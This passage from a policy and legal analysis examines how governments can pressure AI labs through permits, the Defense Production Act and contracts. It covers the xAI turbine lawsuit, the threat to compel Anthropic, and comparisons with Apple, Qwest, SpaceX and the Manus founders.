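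The lawsuit relies on a Clean Air Act provision that lets private citizens sue a polluter when regulators do not. The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits and pollution controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a year could cost xAI up to about $45 million, or about $1.2 billion if the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation. Judges rarely impose the maximum, and because xAI is investing $20 billion in the state, losing the electricity would probably harm it more than the fine.

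On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), it argued that enforcing federal law is the executive's job, that the penalties would go to the Treasury, and that neither federal nor state regulators wanted the case. It also said that xAI's Grok was one of only three models suited to critical missions on secret and top-secret networks. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in an attached statement that Grok had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

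The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits* notes that the United States had never before joined a citizen suit against a private company to demand its dismissal. Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the suit on 19 October. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement by lawyers for the NAACP, says she held that the government could take part but that there was "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the Act that let it end the case alone.

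Eleven days later Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court. xAI can still argue that it relied on what the regulator told it, which seems a fair reason for a lower penalty. Neither ruling decides whether xAI broke the law.

In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency created a category of temporary turbines, with separate emission standards, for turbines that stay in one place for up to 24 months (EPA 2026). If a turbine stays longer, the agency will treat it as never having been temporary. The rule also exempts portable turbines that count as "nonroad engines", but Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* points out that nobody can use this exemption until the agency writes standards for those turbines. The rule governs emissions and doesn't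 replace the construction permits at issue in Southaven.

No public evidence shows that anyone promised xAI lenient treatment in return for its agreement in February to let the military use Grok in classified systems. The Justice Department's help was connected to that agreement, because the department based part of its argument on the military work. But Mississippi had excused the turbines seven months before the agreement, and its governor, Tate Reeves, had his own reason to protect what he called the largest economic development project in the state's history.

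Even without any such promise, the government can gain leverage over a lab by tolerating what it does. While xAI runs turbines that a court might stop, it benefits from the Justice Department's support, which the department can withdraw. Three days before the department moved to protect xAI's electricity, the Commerce Department ordered export restrictions that took Anthropic's best models offline. Whatever the reasons, any lab could see that the government had treated the two companies differently. Brown's rulings make federal protection less valuable, because the government can't promise xAI that nobody else will sue.

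### Empire Wind and the permit as a bargaining tool

There is no evidence from the disputes in Saline, Van Buren and Southaven that officials delayed or threatened a lab's energy permit because the lab had refused a demand. The main measures against Anthropic in 2026 relied on purchasing and export law rather than permits. Such retaliation could still have happened without being noticed, since an official who wants to slow a project can usually find an ordinary reason, and a lab still waiting for its permit may not want to complain.

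The best evidence that the federal government could use permits this way comes from offshore wind. On 16 April 2025, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum ordered construction to stop on Empire Wind, a project off Long Island owned by Equinor, Norway's state-controlled energy company. The project had its federal approvals and was about 30% complete. Burgum said the Biden administration had approved it without enough analysis. Equinor said the delay was costing it up to $50 million a week and that it might soon have to abandon the project.

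Burgum let work resume on 19 May, after talks involving New York's governor, Kathy Hochul. He welcomed what he called Hochul's "willingness to move forward on critical pipeline capacity". The White House described the outcome as a compromise in which New York would get its wind farm and allow new gas pipelines, which the state had blocked. Hochul denied agreeing to any pipeline, and said only that New York would work with the administration on new energy projects that complied with state law.

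Later events fit both accounts. Within days of the release, the pipeline company Williams said it would revive two projects that had failed to get state permits. In November New York approved one of them, an undersea gas pipeline it had rejected before. Hochul might have approved it anyway, since the state was worried about its energy supply. But even without a written agreement, the administration gained from the halt, because it reminded New York that a project the state wanted depended on federal goodwill. Burgum also publicly connected the release with pipelines.

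Settling did not protect Equinor for long either. In December 2025 the Interior Department suspended Empire Wind again, along with four other offshore wind projects, this time citing national security. A federal judge allowed Equinor to resume construction in January 2026.

A lab that builds on private land is less exposed than Equinor. Equinor's turbines stand in federal waters under a federal lease, so one department could stop the whole project. At Saline, Burgum would have had no comparable permit to suspend. A lab that leased one of the Energy Department's sites would be much closer to Equinor's position.

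### What a permit may demand

US courts have limited what officials may demand in return for a building permit. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a beach house, and the commission required them to let the public walk across their beach. The Supreme Court held that such a condition must have an "essential nexus" with the harm that the permit system exists to prevent. This condition failed the test because the commission was concerned about the public's view of the sea from the road, and a path along the beach would not improve that view.

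*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) limited how much a government can demand in return for a permit. A city in Oregon would let Florence Dolan enlarge a shop only if Dolan gave up land for flood control and a cycle path. The justices agreed that both demands were connected to the larger shop, but also required "rough proportionality" between what the city took and the effects of the building. The Court later applied both tests to demands for money. *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) concerned a traffic fee of more than $23,000, set by a general schedule, that George Sheetz had paid to put a manufactured home on a plot in California. The justices held unanimously that conditions imposed by a legislature are not exempt from the tests.

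Under these cases, a county could charge a data centre for the wider road its lorries need, but it would struggle to defend a demand for 5% of the lab's shares. At Saline, the $8 million for fire services is clearly related to the fire risk of a huge building full of electrical equipment, while the $2 million community fund might be harder to justify. No court tested either payment because the developer had agreed to make them.

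*Nollan* and its successors protect property, but the demand a lab most fears may not involve any. If an official offered a permit on condition that a lab drop its ban on mass surveillance, the lab would lose no land or money, so it would need a different argument. It could argue that the official was punishing it for protected speech, as Anthropic did successfully in California, or, more simply, that air pollution law doesn't let a regulator consider a lab's military policy. Either argument should succeed if the official put the condition in writing. Courts are much less help against a delay with no stated motive, because the lab would have to show that the delay was unreasonable while still waiting for the permit.

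Legal scholars disagree about how much of this danger comes from permits themselves. Richard Epstein, in *The Permit Power Meets the Constitution* (1995), called the permit system a "racket". An official can block a project that needs a permit simply by not acting, whereas the government has to go to court and prove its case if the law lets people build first and deals with harm through lawsuits. Epstein wanted to limit permits to projects that threaten serious and imminent harm.

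Eric Biber and J.B. Ruhl replied in *The Permit Power Revisited* (2014) that permits vary too much for such a sweeping judgment. An agency can review each project individually, or it can issue a general permit that anyone may use by meeting published conditions. Officials have far less discretion under a general permit, so they have less to bargain with. Biber and Ruhl would keep individual review for activities whose harm is large or hard to predict.

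Southaven poses a problem for Epstein's argument. xAI built first and its neighbours then went to court, much as Epstein would have preferred, but more than six months after they sued, no judge had ruled on whether the turbines were legal, and the turbines had been running for over a year. Biber and Ruhl's distinction is more useful for judging federal leverage. FERC's tariffs resemble general permits because a lab can read the terms and meet them. When a cabinet secretary chooses "qualifying projects", however, officials have the case-by-case discretion that Epstein feared.

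### Why sunk sites invite hold-up, and what limits it

A data centre is vulnerable to hold-up because its owner can't move the building, the substation or the power contract. Developers sometimes increase this risk by starting construction early. Related Digital obtained a waiver that let it begin building at Saline before it had an air permit, with no guarantee that it would get one. Planet Detroit reported that the company didn't need the waiver because the permit came quickly. If the permit had been late, the company could have been negotiating with the state after building part of the data centre.

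This pressure could be strong because delay is expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that a data centre earns $10 billion a year per gigawatt. A 1.4-gigawatt site would then lose about $1.2 billion for each month it opened late, more than 80 times the $14 million in payments that Saline obtained. The township got so little partly because it bargained before construction, when Related Digital could still have gone elsewhere, and partly because it expected to lose in court.

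Divided authority both raises and lowers this risk. It raises the risk by giving more offices a chance to delay a project, and each can make demands without considering what the developer has already conceded to the others. A county delayed Google's work, for example, even though Google had a township's approval. A developer may therefore concede more in total than it would to a single authority that wanted the project to succeed.

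But these state and local offices mostly want things unrelated to how a lab's models behave. Saline Township wanted fire services and preserved farmland, and Michigan's attorney general wants to protect electricity customers. A federal official trying to punish OpenAI through the Saline site would have had to persuade the township, a utility commission and a state environment department to help, and Michigan's officials answer to different voters than federal officials do.

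The federal government could try to get around this by pressing the state. At Empire Wind it stopped a company's project and, at the least, hoped for something from New York in return. It might also offer a state a favour, or threaten one of the state's projects, to get a lab's permit slowed. This would be awkward to arrange secretly, and a governor who had campaigned on the jobs might refuse, though one who had campaigned against data centres would be easier to persuade.

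Denying a lab a permit would put pressure on it slowly, because its existing sites would keep running and it would have months to sue or build elsewhere. Labs with capacity in several states would have even more time. A lab running on temporary turbines would have much less, because a court order could cut off power that its models already use.

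## The threat to compel a lab under the Defense Production Act

A government can withhold a contract, an export licence or a building permit. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can also order a company to supply something it would rather not sell. Congress passed the Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, to direct steel, aluminium and other materials to weapons production. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to obtain Claude without Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

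### What the Act allows

| Power | What the president can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders (Title I) | Put a defence order ahead of a company's other orders | Routine military purchasing, including software |
| Compelled contracts and allocation (Title I) | Make a company accept a contract, or decide who gets materials, services and facilities | Copper in the Korean War, medical supplies during Covid-19 |
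| Financial support (Title III) | Lend, buy or subsidise to expand production | Minerals, munitions, energy |
| Information demands (Title VII) | Require companies to report on their work | President Biden's 2023 order on AI |

Priority orders are common, but the other Title I powers are largely untested. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a finding by James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's appeals court, that officials have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Biden's order, since rescinded, used the Act to make labs report on training runs, safety tests and model weights. That precedent makes it harder for a lab to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all, but reporting is a much smaller obligation than having to supply the government.

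Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison, though a general sentencing law lets courts fine companies more. Export law is much harsher, with prison terms of up to 20 years. But the government can also ask a court for an injunction against a lab, and a judge can keep raising the fines if the lab ignores it.

Section 707 protects a company from liability for damages or penalties that result from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If a lab had to move computing capacity from a hospital to the Pentagon, the hospital would probably have no claim against it. But the Supreme Court held in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) that Section 707 does not oblige the government to cover a company's losses. The makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces used in Vietnam, had produced it under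 the Act and wanted the government to repay what they had spent settling veterans' claims.

Most of the Act's powers expire on 11 December 2026. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that Congress moved the date from 30 September in a stopgap spending bill. The bill became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). No further extension had been reported by 5 December. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that the protection from liability doesn't expire with the rest. The powers have lapsed before, in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

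A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a longer renewal, H.R. 7688. The bill would extend the Act to 2031 and allow Title I orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Presidents can declare national emergencies on their own and dozens are usually in force, so this limit is weaker than it looks. The bill would also stop presidents from controlling the civilian distribution of a material for more than a year, or about 18 months if they report to Congress that national defence requires it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

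### Essential and dangerous

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he said the government could either compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act or designate it a supply chain risk. Some experts told AP that using the Act in this way would be unprecedented. Lawfare reported that by the Friday deadline the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the designation.

In her August order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin found the two threats inconsistent. Using the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a danger. This was one of her reasons for thinking that officials did not really fear sabotage.

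Both descriptions could be true, since the more the Pentagon depended on Claude, the more dangerous an unreliable Anthropic would have been. But the proposed remedies still conflict. An official who suspects a company of planning to hide flaws in its next model has little reason to force that company to keep supplying models. The two threats make much more sense as ways to get Anthropic to sign.

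### Demanding Claude without the contract terms

Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, described the threat as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety architecture. In Lin's narrower account of the meeting, Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its services without the two restrictions, which were contract terms. Retraining Claude would have been a separate and much larger demand.

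The Pentagon could almost certainly have used a priority order to get Claude ahead of other customers on Anthropic's usual terms. That would not have settled the dispute, because the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted different terms.

The government's best argument is that Claude has the same weights and abilities with or without a usage policy, so removing the policy changes the contract but not the product. Title I lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate, which seems broad enough to cover a change of terms. The contract's history also helps the government, because Anthropic had already dropped most of its restrictions for the Pentagon and had no technical means of enforcing the remaining two.

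Anthropic could reply that its terms are part of the service, as exclusions are part of an insurance policy, and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without these two. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its established terms of sale, but they also let the department direct the company to accept the order anyway.

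A better reply is that allocation means dividing up something scarce. Officials rationed copper in the 1950s because there wasn't enough of it, but the Pentagon can use Claude for surveillance without leaving less for other customers, apart from computing power. Hegseth had also told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. The Act requires the president to find that a material is scarce and critical before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market. But an order about the Pentagon's own access might not count as controlling general distribution, so the government could argue that it doesn't need to make this finding.

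Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, said neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation power favoured the government, which seems right for this demand. A free speech defence would probably not change the result. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court let Congress require law schools to admit military recruiters on equal terms, because hosting a recruiter did not make a school endorse the military's policies. Supplying an unchanged model looks similar to hosting a recruiter.

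### Demanding a retrained model

The Pentagon might not get what it wants even if it wins on the contract terms. In jhallard's hypothetical escalation, the military gets Claude on its own terms, then finds that the model still refuses some requests because Anthropic trained it to. Officials then demand an equally intelligent version that doesn't refuse.

To support that demand, the government could point to the Act's definition of services, which includes the "development" of a critical technology item. The Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA, have long held that a company can be made to accept orders for things it doesn't ordinarily make. The government could also argue that Anthropic already adapts models for government customers, since it trained Claude Gov to handle classified material that the commercial model might refuse.

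Baker thinks FEMA's reading goes beyond the text, and that if Congress wanted the Act to compel new products, that "ought to be clearly stated in the law". The Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of officials' claims to broad powers under ambiguous statutes. A federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone. But the FBI relied on a more general law than the Defense Production Act, so the government would start from a stronger position against a lab.

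The order would also be hard to write because nobody can fully specify how a retrained model should behave, whereas a factory can measure a mask against a standard. In jhallard's scenario, the lab argues that removing a model's alignment training may damage its intelligence, because researchers don't fully understand how the intelligence depends on that training. A court would struggle to tell whether a lab was stalling or had honestly failed.

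The free speech argument is much stronger here. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites with a message she rejected. If training a model is a way of expressing values, making Anthropic's staff train Claude to assist with mass surveillance looks like the same kind of compulsion. The D.C. Circuit gave this argument some support in September, when Judge Katsas described how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution.

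The government could answer that a military model is a tool, and that no soldier would mistake its output for Anthropic's opinion. Both sides could cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The justices recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but Justice Barrett asked whether that still holds when a company leaves the choices to an AI. A court could avoid the First Amendment question by ruling for the lab on the statute alone, which is probably a lab's best chance of winning.

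### The steel seizure

If the Act did not cover retraining, the president might claim the power to order it as commander-in-chief. President Truman made a similar claim in April 1952, when he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. A steelworkers' strike was about to begin, and American troops were fighting in Korea. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* on 2 June, 55 days after the order.

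Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave Truman the power to seize the steel mills. Judges now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, in which he argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done. That power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Truman's seizure fell into the last group, because Congress had considered giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

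An order to supply Claude without its contract terms could fall into Jackson's strongest category if the allocation power covers it. An order to retrain Claude is harder to classify. The government could argue that Congress has accepted FEMA's broad reading of the Act by renewing it more than 50 times. A lab could respond that Congress has never debated whether the president may rewrite a model's values, so the renewals are little evidence that it approved that power.

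*Youngstown* might also help a lab less than people expect from such a famous case. Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's ban exceeded his constitutional powers, because exceeding a statute does not by itself violate the Constitution. If officials relied on the Defense Production Act, a lab would do better to argue that they had misread the Act.

The steel case is more directly relevant to seizing a lab. In 1952 the Act still contained a power to requisition property, but the government's lawyers said its procedures were too slow for the crisis. Congress let that power expire in 1953. The Act therefore no longer lets a president take a lab's data centres or weights, and a president who tried without another statute would be in much the same position as Truman.

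### Owning a lab or directing it

People who call for nationalisation often mean different things. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories if they fail financially, because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months. Such a failure looks distant, as Anthropic's sales have grown about twelvefold in a year. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the left to expropriate the companies because they are dangerous and are embedding themselves in the security state. The subheading offers the owners "$20 and bus fare", which would not meet the Fifth Amendment's requirement of just compensation.

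Others think that nationalisation is already happening by degrees. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on public contracts and export controls as its first steps. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* counts Biden's reporting order among them. This definition is broad enough to cover most arms manufacturers too. Still, ownership is a poor measure of control, since the June export order took two models off the market without the government owning any shares.

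In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both government ownership and central control of AI. He argues that every major technological revolution brings similar calls for political control. This pattern is a reason to be suspicious of the latest calls, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about AI.

Washington would need a new law and a lot of money to buy a frontier lab outright. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request for the whole Defense Production Act was about $30.4 billion, mostly for things like missiles, chemicals and minerals. That would buy about 2% of Anthropic at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking in November. Smaller stakes are more realistic. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reports that a Senate panel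 wants to limit the Pentagon's equity investments and create a board to oversee them.

A government that took over a lab might lose the researchers who made it valuable. California's ban on non-compete agreements lets researchers resign and join a rival the next day. jhallard expects senior alignment researchers to leave first after a forced retraining, since they would object most. Their replacements would have to learn systems that only a few people understand. Meta offered top researchers tens of millions of dollars each but, by jhallard's account, still didn't rejoin the leading labs. Secret work would cause further problems by dividing staff into those with clearances and those without.

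Labs also rent much of their computing power, so a buyer would get contracts and debts along with the weights. The Act might be most useful to the government for redirecting this rented capacity. Data centre capacity is scarce, as copper was, and officials could order a cloud company to serve a cooperative lab's defence work first. jhallard estimates that moving existing capacity would take weeks, compared with months or years for new chips. A lab that had refused the Pentagon's terms could then lose computing power without receiving an order itself.

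### Bargaining under a doubtful threat

A lab that received an order would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend it. A court can do so within a few days, and the government might well lose the case. But Baker observes that the mere availability of a power can be "sufficient leverage", and Rozenshtein thought the legal uncertainty might be the point of Hegseth's threat.

Suppose that keeping its limits is worth 9 units to a lab, after subtracting the lost contract, and that officials offer a compromise worth 6. The lab refuses. Now suppose it sees a 50% chance that officials will issue an order and a 40% chance that the courts would uphold one. An upheld order would reduce the 9 units to zero. Any order, upheld or not, would also take away 3 units through legal fees, distraction and nervous investors. Refusing is now worth 9 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 3, or 5.7, so the lab accepts the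 compromise even though it saw only a 20% chance of losing its limits.

Amodei publicly refused two days after the meeting, so either Anthropic valued its limits more than this imaginary lab does or it doubted that the order would come. There were reasons to doubt it. An order would have shown that the Pentagon needed Claude and kept the military dependent on a supplier it no longer trusted. A defeat in court would also have weakened the Act for every later use.

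Such threats also carry a political risk, because the Act needs regular renewal. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using it against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The 41–0 committee vote seven weeks later suggests that the consensus survived, but that vote was to narrow the powers Hegseth had threatened to use.

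The Pentagon has less reason to repeat the threat over Claude now that it has moved most of its classified work to other models. It would have much more reason if one lab built a model that no rival could match. In April, federal agencies were already preparing to use Mythos, weeks after Hegseth had cut Anthropic off. A lab with an unmatched model would be in its strongest bargaining position but would also face its greatest risk of a compulsory order.

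## Refusals compared across Apple, Qwest, SpaceX and Chinese AI firms

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it could rely on large commercial sales, and the government could replace it within months. Other technology companies have faced governments from very different positions. Apple had little government business to lose when it resisted the FBI in 2016. The founders of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, found in 2026 that they needed official permission to leave China.

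### Apple and the locked iPhone

In December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered Farook's work iPhone. It had a warrant to search it and consent from the phone's owner, the county health department, but it didn't have the passcode. The phone imposed delays between wrong guesses and could erase its data after ten of them. Without those protections, a computer could have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes, at the 80 milliseconds per guess that Apple published for its phones.

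On 16 February 2016 Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge, ordered Apple to help the FBI get around the protections, which meant writing new software. Pym acted under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". Because the Act is general, courts rely on a test from *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), in which the Supreme Court made a phone company help the FBI record the numbers dialled from a suspect's line. The two sides applied the test very differently in the US Department of Justice's *Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016) and Apple's March reply (Apple, 2016).

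| Question for the court | Government | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Is the company closely enough connected with the case? | Apple wrote and owns the software that was blocking the search | Apple did not own the phone and had no existing way into it |
| Is the burden reasonable? | Apple writes code for a living, and could keep the new software and destroy it afterwards | Adapting the software to another phone of the same model would take minutes, and a leak would endanger every user |
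| Is the company's help necessary? | Technicians from both sides knew of no other workable method | The government had not shown that it needed Apple |

Apple had the better argument about the burden. The phone company in the 1977 case already used the recording devices for its own purposes, whereas Apple would have had to create something it considered dangerous. The government said the order concerned a single phone, but FBI director James Comey told Congress he would "of course" go back to the courts for more.

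Apple also argued that the FBI was asking a judge for a power Congress had declined to grant. Officials had considered seeking a law on access to encrypted devices but dropped the idea in 2015. In August of that year, Robert Litt, the intelligence agencies' top lawyer, wrote to colleagues that the hostile mood in Congress "could turn in the event of a terrorist attack". His remark suggests that some officials saw such a case as a chance to win a wider argument, though the FBI's interest in Farook's phone may still have been sincere.

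According to Apple, a footnote in one of the government's briefs implied that if Apple would not write the software, officials might go further and seek its source code and the private signature that iPhones use to recognise genuine Apple software. For a frontier lab, the nearest equivalent would be an order to hand over a model's weights so the government could retrain the model itself.

No court decided whether Pym's order was lawful. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party might be able to open the phone. It reported success a week later, and Pym cancelled the order on 29 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*. The US Department of Justice (2016) said it had ended the case "based solely" on the outside party's help. A parallel case in New York ended similarly. A magistrate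 judge had ruled for Apple and the government had appealed, but in April someone supplied the passcode, according to the Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*.

The FBI could have found its alternative to Apple's help sooner. *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), by the US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, found that one FBI unit chief knew of a vendor that was almost 90% of the way to a solution. That official began contacting vendors only after a meeting on 11 February, five days before the government told the court that it needed Apple. The inspector general found that Comey's testimony to Congress was accurate when given, because the FBI could not open the phone at that point. But the head of the unit responsible for the phone had not asked partner units to check with their vendors. When the solution ended the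 case against Apple, this official was frustrated and asked the colleague who had found it why they had done so.

Part of the FBI therefore wanted a precedent as well as the data. The phone turned out to hold only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018).

Apple had the money to wait for the courts, and the government relied on a court order that left the company free to keep selling phones in the meantime. Its sales in the 2016 financial year were $215.6 billion, or almost $600 million a day, according to Apple's *Unaudited Condensed Consolidated Statements of Operations*. Apple never had to choose between obeying a final order and paying fines for contempt of court, so its refusal is good evidence that a rich company can contest an order but no evidence that Apple would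 have defied a final one.

### Qwest and the National Security Agency

Qwest, a Denver phone company, wanted government business that an agency could give to someone else. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said the National Security Agency (NSA) did so after Qwest refused a request in 2001. The evidence falls well short of proving that the government punishes refusal, though people often cite the case as proof.

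Nacchio and Qwest's government liaison, James Payne, met NSA officials at the agency's headquarters in Maryland on 27 February 2001. They discussed Groundbreaker, a project to modernise the agency's computer systems. Infowarrior's *Documents*, a news report reposted to a mailing list, puts the project's value at $100 million. In July the agency chose other companies for the work. These events are fairly well documented.

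The rest of the account depends on Nacchio's claims. In papers that a federal court unsealed in October 2007, his lawyers said the NSA had raised a second subject at the meeting. They said Nacchio thought the request was illegal and repeatedly refused it, and that Qwest lost work as a result. Censors blacked out the subject throughout the papers.

Nacchio also had a strong reason to make the claim. Prosecutors had charged him with selling Qwest shares while he knew the company was in trouble, and he wanted to show that he had expected large secret contracts. The judge ruled that he could tell the jury he had left the meeting optimistic about revenue from the NSA, but not what else had happened there, according to ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO*. Nacchio never testified. Boulder Weekly's *Nacchio’s trial, defense and conviction* reports that his lawyers thought cross-examination too risky. A jury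 convicted him in April 2007 on 19 counts of insider trading, and no court has tested the retaliation claim.

The government's answer has gaps too. Law360's *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations* reported that prosecutors had unsealed documents refuting the claim that Qwest lost contracts. One document listed Qwest among more than a dozen "strategic vendors" to the Eagle Alliance, the group that won Groundbreaker. So the NSA had not shut Qwest out altogether, but it could still have denied Qwest the lead role, which is worth more than a supporting one. emptywheel's *Update on the Government’s Response to Nacchio* (2007), a post on a national security blog, also objects that prosecutors wrote the filing in February 2007, before Nacchio made some of the claims that newspapers thought it refuted.

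Qwest's better-known refusal was to give the NSA its customers' phone records. In 2006 USA Today reported that the company had asked the NSA to get approval from the special court that oversees surveillance, or at least a letter from the attorney general's office. The agency would do neither, and Qwest did not hand over the records. According to the newspaper, as quoted by Truthdig, NSA officials appealed to Qwest's patriotism and told the company it was the only large phone company holding out.

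According to a newspaper report carried by LawFuel, Nacchio said in 2006 that he had refused the request for records in late 2001, after the attacks of 11 September. The NSA had already awarded Groundbreaker in July, so that refusal can't have cost Qwest the contract. The claim of retaliation therefore depends entirely on the censored request from February. The claim could be true, but it can't be checked against the public record.

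Qwest could survive losing Groundbreaker, which would have added less than 1% to its annual revenue of well over $10 billion. The contracts mattered more to Nacchio personally, because he had promised investors growth that the ordinary business wasn't delivering. An agency can pressure an executive in that position with a contract the company could easily do without. Executives at an AI lab preparing to go public may be in a similar position.

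### SpaceX and the contracts with no substitute

SpaceX had far more federal money at stake than Qwest, and President Trump publicly threatened to cut it off. On 5 June 2025, during a quarrel over Elon Musk's attacks on his budget bill, Trump wrote that the easiest way to save money would be to end the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would decommission Dragon, the spacecraft that carries astronauts and cargo to the International Space Station (Grush, McBride and Pashankar, 2025, *Trump Threat to Pull Musk Contracts Imperils US Space Ambitions*). He retracted the statement within hours.

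The dispute with SpaceX was about its owner's opinions, not a refusal of any government demand. It is still relevant because officials then assessed what they would lose by carrying out the threat. On 9 June the General Services Administration asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies to fill in "scorecards" on their SpaceX contracts. These listed each contract's value and whether a competitor could do the work, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

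The Journal described the motive as a search for waste, while Reuters' sources said the White House wanted to be ready for possible retaliation. Fox Business' *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam* relays the Reuters report and puts the contracts at about $22 billion. The review started four days after the president's threat, which makes a search for waste harder to believe as the motive, even though checking contracts that large for waste is reasonable at any time.

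Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) reported that officials had concluded the Pentagon and NASA could not do without most of their SpaceX contracts. The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump Just Can’t Quit Elon Musk’s SpaceX* reported that only a few remained open to further scrutiny. Boeing had built a rival capsule for astronauts, but NASA brought it back empty from its first crewed test flight in 2024 because of faults, and the two astronauts returned on a SpaceX Dragon.

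The administration could still hurt SpaceX by withholding future work, which wouldn't interrupt anything the government already relied on. Reuters reported that Pentagon officials were considering a smaller role for the company in Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system. A company can therefore lose future contracts even if the government can't currently replace it.

Depending on an irreplaceable supplier also gives customers a reason to look for alternatives. Semafor noted that other countries had begun seeking alternatives to SpaceX's satellites because of Musk's unpredictability. The Pentagon also looked for alternatives to Anthropic, and could switch quickly because several labs had models that were good enough. Building a second spacecraft that can carry astronauts takes many years, so SpaceX's position was much safer than that of any lab not far ahead of its rivals.

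### Manus, DeepSeek and permission to travel

Chinese AI firms depend on their government for more than any of the American companies do. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to register their models and pass a security assessment. Labs also need Beijing's permission to import Nvidia's H200 chips, and US restrictions push them towards Chinese-made chips. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports that tighter American rules have reduced the chip supply and given Beijing another reason to speed up the growth of its own chip industry. But in the best-documented interventions of 2025 and 2026, the government used its control over people's travel.

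Manus is an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it laid off staff in China and moved to Singapore. Meta bought the company that December for about $2 billion.

Chinese officials began investigating almost at once. In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned two Manus founders based in Singapore, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). On 27 April the commission prohibited the sale to Meta in a one-line statement, which the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) called an unexpected move.

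The commission had defensible grounds for objecting to the sale. It concluded that the sale broke rules on foreign investment and technology exports despite the move to Singapore (The Next Web, 2026). Many governments screen foreign purchases of sensitive technology, and any company could avoid screening if it only had to move its head office shortly before a sale. Detaining the founders inside the country during the investigation is harder to justify, because the commission could have blocked the deal without it. But their presence in Beijing meant that anyone trying to complete or defend the sale had to consider what might happen to the founders.

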